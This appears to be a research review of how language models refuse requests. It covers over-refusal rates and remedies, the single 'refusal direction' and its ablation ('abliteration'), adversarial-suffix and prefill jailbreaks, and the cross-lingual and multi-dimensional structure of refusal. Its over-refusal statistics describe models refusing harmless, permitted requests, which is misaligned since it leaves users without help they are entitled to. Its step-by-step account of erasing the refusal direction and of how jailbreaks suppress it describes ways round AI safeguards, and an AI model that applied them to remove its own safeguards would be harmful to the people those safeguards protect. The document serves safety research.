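Lu and colleagues added a training stage, contrastive refinement, before standard refusal training to try to separate harmless requests from harmful ones. This stage uses the 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. It adjusts the model so that prompts of the same kind get similar internal vectors and prompts of different kinds get dissimilar ones, with the most weight on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

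The mathematical argument for this is that the size of $K$ has an upper limit that depends on how similar the two internal vectors are, so pushing them apart lowers the limit. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a lower $K$, so Lu and colleagues also measured $K$ and found that it fell substantially. However, they measured it on prompts from XSTest, and the new stage had already used XSTest's safe prompts.

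The table compares standard refusal training with the same training after contrastive refinement. The last column shows how often a language-model judge preferred the refined model's replies to the standard model's.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refined model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
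| Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

OR-Bench is a fairer test than XSTest because the training didn't use it. Exposure to XSTest's prompts can't explain the whole gain, since adding them to ordinary fine-tuning raised the share answered to only 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and left Llama-3-8B at 59%. Safety fell by at most two points, and the smallest model became safer. But Llama-3-8B's score on one set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and the judge slightly preferred the standard versions of the two larger models. An alternative that edits internal vectors while the model runs did as well on OR-Bench for Qwen2.5-7B, but the judge preferred its replies in only 35.7% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues likewise found that steering their audio models reduced over-refusal but also made them refuse fewer harmful requests.

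Lu and colleagues counted answers by searching for refusal phrases, so evasive replies may have inflated the gains.

Kim and Kim's remedy changes the training examples but not the training procedure. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests. One version used a stock refusal followed by reasons, and another used the reasons alone. A third gave reasons that named the action in the request, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behaviour is illegal". The table gives the share of harmful requests answered in each of two test sets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

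| Replies in training | Llama-3.1-8B: XSTest answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: XSTest answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Reasons naming the action | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |

The models trained on reasons alone still declined nearly all harmful requests, usually by explaining why the act was illegal or dangerous. On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, they did about as well as the models trained with stock refusals. Mistral went from answering almost none of the harmful requests to answering 6% to 8% of them. That rise would matter a great deal if the requests concerned weapons, but for everyday use, the gain in answers to harmless requests could easily outweigh it.

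Both remedies come from experiments on small models with light safety training. Kim and Kim's best model still failed to answer 17% of XSTest's safe prompts, whereas the worst commercial model in Jordan's screen refused 2.8%. Commercial developers have evidently found other ways to avoid crude misreadings of harmless words. Nobody has shown that either remedy would help with the harder prompts that commercial models still refuse.

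### When is a refusal a mistake?

An over-refusal rate is accurate only if the requests are correctly labelled harmless, and reasonable people disagree about many requests. PHTest, another set of generated prompts, labels such cases controversial. In Jordan's screen, Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of PHTest's harmless prompts and 20.1% of its controversial ones. The classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 3.3% and 12.4%, respectively. A test that labelled both groups harmless would report a higher over-refusal rate from the same replies.

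Part of the disagreement concerns what an answer would give the user. Jordan sorted refused prompts by whether a full answer would provide something to use directly, such as instructions, code or a message to send, or only an opinion or explanation. Where the classifying models agreed, about 92% of the refused prompts were of the first type. Jordan then tested rewritten versions of 265 of these that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The new versions asked for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting made no difference.

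So the topic alone rarely caused these refusals. Both honest and dishonest users might ask for a script or a persuasive message, and it is seldom possible to tell them apart from a single prompt. Some refusals counted as errors in these tests are therefore better described as disagreements about acceptable risk. No comparison was made with rewrites that changed only the wording of the original request, so gentler phrasing could explain some of the effect.

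People who disclose suicidal thoughts may not be asking for anything a model could refuse. They usually need a response to their distress, and a refusal can leave them without one.

*Risk and Refusal* tested eight models on about 3,200 social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One judge recorded whether the model engaged with the person, and another checked the reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving inaccurate information. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%. Most of the others, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost always engaged. But on the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 17.8% for the best model to 63.9% for the worst.

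Telling the models which signs of suicidal thinking a post contained made them engage more, but didn't make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Also giving the models instructions written with clinicians cut the share of faulty Reddit replies to between 1.9% and 3.3% for all eight models. These instructions explained how to acknowledge the person's distress, ask about immediate safety and suggest support.

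The researchers also suppressed refusal in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B by removing a direction found using harmful requests, none of them about suicide. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the share of faulty replies to the Reddit posts rose from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% for Llama. Both models also mentioned the risk of suicide less often.

This complicates the account by Maskey and colleagues, who found that the shared direction worked poorly for controlling over-refusal in the same Llama model. It may work better here because a disclosure isn't embedded in a task such as translation, but nobody has tested that.

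In a further experiment, the researchers kept the clinicians' instructions in place and restored part of the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini. Its refusals on the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the share of faulty replies hardly changed, rising from 2.9% to 3.7%. The instructions had improved the replies themselves as well as making refusal less likely.

These results depend on the judgments of a small language model, GPT-5-nano, which may find more faults in longer replies because they contain more text. They also can't show whether a reply with fewer faults would help the person who receives it.

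## What did the single-direction experiments show?

Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. They based this on two experiments with 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, the smallest of which had 1.8 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from the residual stream, all 13 models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too.

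*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, reports that the researchers first searched for the individual parts of the network, such as attention heads, that produce a refusal. They found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce one common signal in the residual stream, and that the model refuses whenever this signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should prevent refusals of harmful requests, and adding it should cause refusals of harmless ones.

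### From two averages to one direction

To find the signal, the researchers ran each model on a set of harmful instructions, $H$, and a set of harmless ones, $S$. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They recorded the residual stream $x(t)$ for each instruction $t$ after the model had read it and before it began to reply. They then averaged the vectors in each set and subtracted one average from the other, a method known as difference-in-means:

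$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t)$$

One harmful request may be about computers and another about money, but averaging smooths out such differences within each set. This leaves $r$ with whatever consistently separates the two sets.

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 1). The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Dividing by the length gives $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

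The calculation gives a different $r$ at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The researchers tested all of these candidates for each model on a separate set of instructions. They kept the one that prevented the most refusals when erased, provided that it also caused refusal when added and otherwise had little effect on the model's behaviour.

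### Erasing and adding

Erasing a direction is called directional ablation. It measures how far a vector extends along $\hat{r}$ and subtracts exactly that part:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}^{\top}x)$$

For the harmful average, $x = (5, 5)$, the component along $\hat{r}$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. Seven times $\hat{r}$ is (4.2, 5.6), and subtracting this from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along $\hat{r}$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$, and the part at right angles to $\hat{r}$ is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues made this subtraction at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise have restored the component.

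The opposite test is a form of activation steering, and uses the full difference vector rather than its direction alone:

$$x' = x + r$$

Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5), which is the harmful average. The researchers made this change at a single layer, and the later layers ran on the result.

The two operations aren't exact opposites. In the example, the average vector for harmless requests has a component of 2 along $\hat{r}$, but ablation sets this component to 0 in any vector it edits. The edited vector therefore differs from that of a typical harmless request, and could be one the model never normally produces. This is a reason to check what else ablation changes.

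Abliteration writes the same projection permanently into a model's weights. In a later comment on the preview, one of the paper's supervisors counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### What the two tests establish

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and Llama Guard 2 flagged many of the replies as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca. In one example from the preview, Gemma 7B was asked why gamification matters in education and replied that it was inappropriate and could be addictive.

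Erasing the direction tests whether the model needs it to refuse. If refusals stop, they must have depended on something the direction carries, but the direction may not represent refusal itself. For example, a model might first compute a signal that a request is harmful, which then triggers a separate signal that produces the refusal. Erasing either signal would stop the refusal.

Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. If a model then refuses a harmless request, the direction was sufficient while the rest of the network ran normally. This doesn't show that ordinary refusals arise the same way, because a strong push along some other direction might also cause one. Neither test can show that only one such direction exists, and later studies have found several.

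How the researchers chose the direction also affects how much the addition test proves. For the preview, they selected it only for its ability to prevent refusal, so the test could have shown that it didn't also cause refusal. For the paper, they required the direction to pass both tests on the selection set, so its success at causing refusal was partly built in. However, they used new instructions for the final tests, which shows that the effect wasn't limited to the instructions used for selection.

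Researchers had already steered language models before these experiments. The preview cites Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 added a direction for harmfulness to Vicuna 13B and raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. It also cites Rimsky and colleagues, who could steer a model's multiple-choice answers about refusal but couldn't reliably prevent refusals in free text. The main advance in 2024 was to prevent refusals in free text in many models with the same simple method.

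### When Llama-2 kept its safeguards

The results depend heavily on the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues measured attack success on HarmBench for models with the projection written into their weights. They ran each model with and without its default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message.

For Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate was 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. The 13B and 70B versions stayed below 10% with the prompt and exceeded 60% without it. The Qwen models were much less sensitive to the prompt, with rates of roughly 75% to 84% in both conditions.

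Llama-2's default prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful content. One plausible explanation is that the edit removes the refusals learned in post-training but leaves the ability to follow instructions, so the model still refuses when the prompt tells it to. If so, the direction isn't necessary for every refusal, even in a model where erasing it usually prevents them. The figures are not enough to test this explanation, because some of the failed attempts may have produced evasive or useless answers rather than refusals.

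The same edited 7B model produced these two very different rates, so studies of abliteration should report the system prompt alongside the success rate. In most cases, the edited models scored about as well as before on tests of general ability, though these tests cover only some possible side effects.

### How adversarial suffixes suppress the signal

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. These suffixes are found by automated search. Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to examine how one such suffix worked on the smallest Qwen model.

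The experiment compared harmful requests alone, followed by an adversarial suffix, and followed by random text of the same length. The model's internal vectors for the harmful requests alone had a large component along the refusal direction. Random text reduced that component only slightly, while the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level seen for harmless requests. The added length therefore can't explain the suffix's effect.

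The researchers also looked at the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. With the adversarial suffix added, these heads took much less of their information from the harmful request and much more from the suffix, so they no longer wrote a strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The suffix had an effect similar to ablation, although the attacker changed only the text.

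This account is based on one small model and one suffix, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports it with a broader analysis, which links a suffix's effectiveness to how strongly it dominates the model's internal processing. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked at finer-grained features related to refusal and found that they changed little when a jailbreak failed. The best-known method of searching for suffixes didn't work on either of the two models in that study, so it used suffixes from another source. Successful attacks often seem to suppress refusal signals, but the evidence doesn't show that every suffix works through attention.

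### What might the direction represent?

Arditi and colleagues call $r$ a refusal direction because of its effect on behaviour, and they make no claim about its meaning. The preview suggests it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation.

The uncertainty arises because the two sets of instructions differ in harmfulness, in topic and in how the models respond to them. The harmful set contains many requests about weapons and fraud, while Alpaca consists mostly of ordinary tasks. The models refuse almost all of the harmful instructions and answer almost all of the Alpaca ones. The difference between the averages can mix all three contrasts, and collecting more examples of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

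To separate refusal from harm, researchers need cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Maskey and colleagues studied the second kind, called over-refusals.

Arditi and colleagues found that the direction also distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones in the base models. This suggests that post-training doesn't create the whole signal, but may connect an existing distinction to refusal. It also makes it less likely that $r$ represents only the decision to refuse.

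The 13 models date from 2023 and early 2024, and many developers have changed their training methods since then. The preview warned that the result might not hold for later models.

### Does the direction carry over to other languages?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction merely reflects English wording, such as the typical opening of an apology. If it did, it should have little effect when a user writes in Chinese. They translated the instructions used by Arditi and colleagues into 13 languages, gave each model 572 harmful prompts per language, and used WildGuard to judge the replies after translating them back into English.

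Erasing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages, across models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Erasing a direction extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts instead brought compliance to around 90% or more in almost every language. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel.

These results make it very unlikely that $r$ represents only English phrasing. They are weaker evidence about whether it represents harm, topic or refusal, because a translation usually preserves all three.

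Yoruba was the exception: even before any edit, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts, compared with 1.9% of English ones. For Gemma-2-9B, erasing the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, so the direction still had some influence there, though it had been triggering refusals far less often than in other languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are tighter and further apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Separation can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful German prompts even though its score was lower in German than in Yoruba.

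Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few resources for training language models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered after Ivanova erased directions from different languages.

| Direction erased | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
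|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The last two columns are easy to misread. The model answered 92.0% of Tajik requests after the Tajik direction was erased, but that was also the rate without any edit. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining room for an increase each edit used up. If $c_0$ is the compliance rate before the edit and $c_1$ the rate afterwards,

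$$\Delta = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

For the English direction and Bashkir requests, this is $(0.977 - 0.879)/(1 - 0.879) \approx 0.81$, so the edit removed about four fifths of the few refusals that were left. For the Tajik direction and Tajik requests, $\Delta$ is 0. The Bashkir direction gives a negative value for Bashkir requests because the model answered fewer of them after the edit.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any of the languages tested. The figures largely support this for Bashkir. But the Tajik direction has a $\Delta$ of about 0.63 on Belarusian requests, slightly more than the 0.56 that Ivanova counts as successful transfer for the Belarusian direction on Tajik requests. The Tajik direction therefore has some effect, though it is clearly weaker than the English one.

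The study covers one model and relies on machine translation. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. Poor translations could therefore explain some of the failure. Another possible reason is that the model seldom refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, leaving little refusal behaviour from which to extract a direction.

The English direction works in all four languages, so the main problem seems to be that harmful requests in some languages don't activate it strongly enough. *Minionese* reports evidence for this from 18 languages and three models. When the researchers fitted five directions to each model, only one separated harmful from harmless prompts well across languages, and even that one barely did so in the languages with the fewest resources. The researchers did not change this weak signal and observe the replies, so the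 study doesn't show whether strengthening it would help.

Ivanova's other experiment tested this by adding the English direction, which reduced compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop for Gemma-2-9B in Yoruba, from 58% to 28%. However, these figures cover only harmful requests. In the original English experiments, adding the direction also made models refuse harmless requests, so this fix could make models refuse ordinary questions in these languages too.

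## Is refusal really one-dimensional?

The single-direction experiments did not establish whether other directions would have worked too, or whether models use the same mechanism to decline incomplete requests as to decline to help with a crime. Researchers have proposed four accounts of how models produce refusals. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because some of them explain different things.

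### Four accounts

The simplest account is that one direction controls refusal. In the most plausible version of this account, many parts of the network detect many kinds of problem, but they all add to one signal, and the model refuses when that signal is strong. If so, restoring the signal should be enough to bring refusal back, even if the parts that normally produce the signal remain disrupted.

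Wollschläger and colleagues argued in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that several independent directions control refusal and form what they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of its basic directions in which no weight is negative:

$$C = \{\, a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2 + \dots + a_k r_k \;:\; a_i \ge 0 \,\}$$

If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). On this account, the direction found by subtracting averages is only one of many that work. The angle between two directions doesn't show whether they are independent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing one direction can still affect another at right angles to it.

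*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* proposes that most refusals use the same group of internal features, and that a larger group of other features determines the style of a refusal or responds to particular topics.

The last account is that refusal is a distributed computation, in which many parts of the network have overlapping roles and none is essential. This would explain why removing individual parts often has no effect.

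### What a cosine of 0.5 means

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concern safety, such as refusals to write hate speech or help with crimes. Others are replies to requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. One kind is over-refusal. The researchers found a direction for each kind by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and then compared the directions by their cosine similarity:

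$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6. The unit vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.5, 0.87)$, for instance, have a cosine of 0.5. Erasing $a$ from $b$ leaves $(0, 0.87)$, so $b$ keeps 87% of its length. In general, a unit vector with cosine $c$ to the erased direction keeps $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its length, which is only 44% at a cosine of 0.9.

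The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were close, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Sampling variation doesn't explain these differences, because new samples of the same kind of refusal gave directions with average cosines above 0.95.

A cosine of 0.5 shows that two directions differ, but it is also weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The researchers subtracted the average for one pool of harmless prompts in 10 of the 11 calculations, and this alone can create overlap. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal, $a$ and $b$, and the harmless average, $c$, all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then

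$$\cos(a - c,\; b - c) = \frac{c^{\top} c}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

even though $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common.

The part of the network where the researchers took their measurements may add to the overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated how many dimensions the residual stream effectively uses just before a reply begins. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along axis $i$, the estimate is

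$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This number equals 10 if ten axes vary equally, and is close to 1 if one axis dominates. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four open-weight models, although their vectors contain thousands of numbers. With so few effective dimensions, unrelated directions often overlap by chance. In three of the models, only 5% of randomly drawn directions exceeded a cosine of 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model. Gemma was not among them, but if it is similar, many of the typical cosines between kinds of refusal are barely above chance. The much higher cosines among the safety directions are better evidence of a common component.

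### Different directions, similar behaviour

The researchers then steered each model along each of the 11 directions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were mostly similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* concludes that the directions act as a single shared control over refusal.

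These figures exaggerate the similarity, because differences between directions are hard to see when a model already refuses nearly everything. With weaker steering, over-refusal in Gemma ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the direction. A fairer comparison is how much over-refusal each direction causes for the same gain in refusal of harmful prompts. Five directions reached 98% refusal of harmful prompts at some steering strength, with over-refusal between 65% and 88%, so the trade-off is similar across directions but not identical.

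Steering also cannot show whether one direction or a cone of directions controls refusal. Two unit vectors at right angles each have a component of 0.71 along the direction midway between them, so a strong enough push along either one would cause refusal even if the model responded only to the midway direction.

The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. A language-model judge classified 25 refusals for each direction. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 refusals cited the model's nature or lack of ability. When they steered it along the direction for professional advice, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in other models. In Llama and Qwen, steering along the first of these directions most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

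### What remains after the safety direction is gone

If all refusals depended on one direction, erasing a direction derived from safety refusals should also stop models from refusing incomplete or impossible requests. The researchers tested this with 47 requests of each kind. The table shows the share that each model still refused after the erasure.

| Request | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
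|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Has no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Is incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* puts the remaining refusal rate outside the safety categories at roughly 30% to 50%, although some of the Llama and Qwen figures are lower. The Gemma figures are the clearest because the researchers chose requests that Gemma normally refuses. They reused these requests for Llama and Qwen, which may have answered some of them before any change. The division between safety and other refusals is also imperfect, since Llama still refused 43% of the requests in another safety category.

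The researchers infer that refusals outside the safety categories rely on additional components. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for some of them is that the model can't do what the user asked. Erasing a direction can't give a text-only model the ability to hear a recording, so it may still reply, correctly, that it can't transcribe one. The refusal classifier also counted some requests for clarification as refusals, in cases where human annotators disagreed. A better test would use requests that the model could fulfil if it stopped declining.

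The same study shows that a direction's effect depends heavily on the prompts used to find it. In Gemma, none of the 11 directions for individual kinds of refusal removed more than about 14% of refusals in a mixed test. Two selections of prompts from the same dataset gave directions that removed 2% and 76% of refusals. So the failure of one direction is poor evidence that no direction would work.

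According to the main text, a direction built from all 11 kinds of refusal removed 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models. In the detailed results, those figures belong to directions built in other ways, while directions that drew evenly on all 11 kinds averaged between 27% and 46%, depending on the model and the number of prompts. This weakens the claim that mixing kinds of refusal isolates a shared core, though other directions in the study did suppress refusals across many categories.

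### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model can't know. Another would make a similar request about a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two were controls, versions of these requests changed as little as possible to make them answerable. This gave each kind of refusal its own baseline, so topic and wording had less effect on the comparison.

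The researchers tested three chat models and three versions they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ each have a component of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ along the direction midway between them and $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$ perpendicular to it. For a cosine of 0.75, these are 0.94 and 0.35, so the two directions have most of their content in common but still differ substantially.

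Son and colleagues tested whether probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, transfer from one kind of refusal to the other. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Cosine can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

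The researchers conclude that the decision to refuse forms first, and that later layers determine whether the reason is missing knowledge or safety. The asymmetry fits this account, but it could also come from the prompts, since invented names might make the knowledge cases easy to recognise in a way the safety cases are not. The researchers kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results describe clear cases better than borderline ones.

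### Features inside a direction

A direction can combine several signals, much as an average can conceal differences between groups. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few active features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $z_j$, which is zero for most features at any moment. The vector $b$ is constant. Researchers can remove a feature by setting its $z_j$ to zero, which lets them test smaller parts of the signal than they could by erasing a whole direction.

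*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scores features by how much more often they are active in refusals of harmful requests than in answers to harmless ones. A feature active in 80% of the refusals and 10% of the answers would score 0.7. For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features among about 16,000. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. Steering with a handful of top features raised refusal and over-refusal about as much as steering along a full direction.

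The overlap is the main evidence for a shared core, but the measured figure may overstate it. Khindkar and Povarova report that an autoencoder of this type for the same Gemma model has an average of about 91 features active at a time. Lists of 1,000 could therefore include many features with little connection to refusal. The shared pool of harmless prompts may also have made the lists more alike.

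The meaning of individual features is also uncertain. Researchers asked GPT-4 to label features from the prompts that activated them most, and one feature's label changed with the set of prompts. GPT-4 linked it to messages that cause public harm in a mixed set of prompts, but to requests for unsupported media in a set of prompts that exceed a model's abilities.

### Removing the features for one kind of refusal

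Khindkar and Povarova tested whether features specific to one kind of refusal can be removed without affecting another. Before any features were removed, Gemma-2-9B refused every harmful request and every question about its own instructions. Removing features associated with harmful requests lowered the refusal rate for those requests to 55% but left the rate for questions about its instructions at 100%. Removing features associated with those questions lowered their refusal rate to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing random features changed nothing. These rates are imprecise because they tested only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, but the difference between the two kinds is large.

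Despite the drop to 35%, removing the features mostly changed how Gemma declined to reveal its instructions. A second judge labelled formal refusals and evasive replies separately. By its labels, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40% and evasions rose from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% of replies that were neither.

Another experiment shows the same effect on the style of a refusal, which the researchers call its register. They added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to questions about its instructions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength did not produce this rise. Adding the direction for questions about its instructions while Gemma responded to harmful requests changed its wording much less. When the researchers strengthened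 features for harmful requests while the model responded to ordinary questions, it refused 8 of 50, and in one reply it described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous.

Removing a feature can show that a behaviour depends on it under the conditions tested, provided that removing random features has no such effect and the model still writes sensible text. Removing a feature can't show what it represents, just as erasing a direction can't show what the direction represents.

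When removing a feature has no effect, the result is even harder to interpret. Prakash and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features whose removal turns refusals into answers. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they found "hydra" features that stay inactive until earlier features are suppressed. A model with such backup features could keep refusing after losing a feature that it normally uses.

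### Tracing the refusal signal

A circuit study looks for the connections between parts of a network that produce a behaviour. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) did this for the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B. They compared a normal run of the model with one in which they had erased the refusal direction, and estimated how much each of about 261,000 connections contributed to the difference. They then tested the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, just over 1% of the total, on 64 new harmful prompts.

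| Condition | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 93.8% |
| Direction erased | 6.3% |
| Direction erased, but the 3,000 connections keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 connections take their values from the erased run | 20.3% |

The difference between 93.8% and 95.3% is one prompt, so keeping 3,000 connections normal was enough to preserve refusal. Disrupting them removed most of it.

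The researchers also tested whether these connections work through the refusal direction or by some other route. They disrupted the 3,000 connections and restored only the vectors' component along that direction, a single number at each token. To measure the effect, they used the log-odds of refusal, which rise as a typical refusal opening becomes more likely. The log-odds were 4.94 in the normal model, −9.73 after the disruption and 4.10 after the restoration, so the share recovered was

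$$\frac{4.10 - (-9.73)}{4.94 - (-9.73)} \approx 0.94$$

This is the best evidence here for one control direction because it links that direction to the parts of the model that normally produce refusals, which steering alone can't do. The method doesn't always support a single direction. In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, replacing the component along one direction explained less than a third of the natural change in behaviour.

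The refusal result covers only one model and only harmful requests. The researchers found the connections by erasing the direction, so their search was more likely to find parts of the network that act through it. They state that they don't claim all natural refusal is one-dimensional. In another of their tests, the model still refused 31% of requests after they erased the direction.

### A search that found no compact part

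Kwon (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which studied prefill jailbreaks. These attacks force the start of the model's reply so that it seems to have agreed already. Under a weakened version of the attack, a small Qwen model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Because all the requests were harmful and met the same attack, comparing the two groups should show what separates refusal from compliance, though differences between the requests may also matter.

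Subtracting the average vectors for refused and answered requests gave a direction that separated the two groups poorly. The best such direction across all the layers and positions tested scored 0.73. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request ranks above an answered one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe, which can weight every number in the vector freely, scored about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision to refuse is spread over several dimensions.

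The linear probe's score of 0.85 also comes from a single direction, because the probe reduces each vector to one number, its component along the probe's weights. The comparison therefore shows that subtracting averages missed the best direction for reading the decision, but not that the decision needs several directions.

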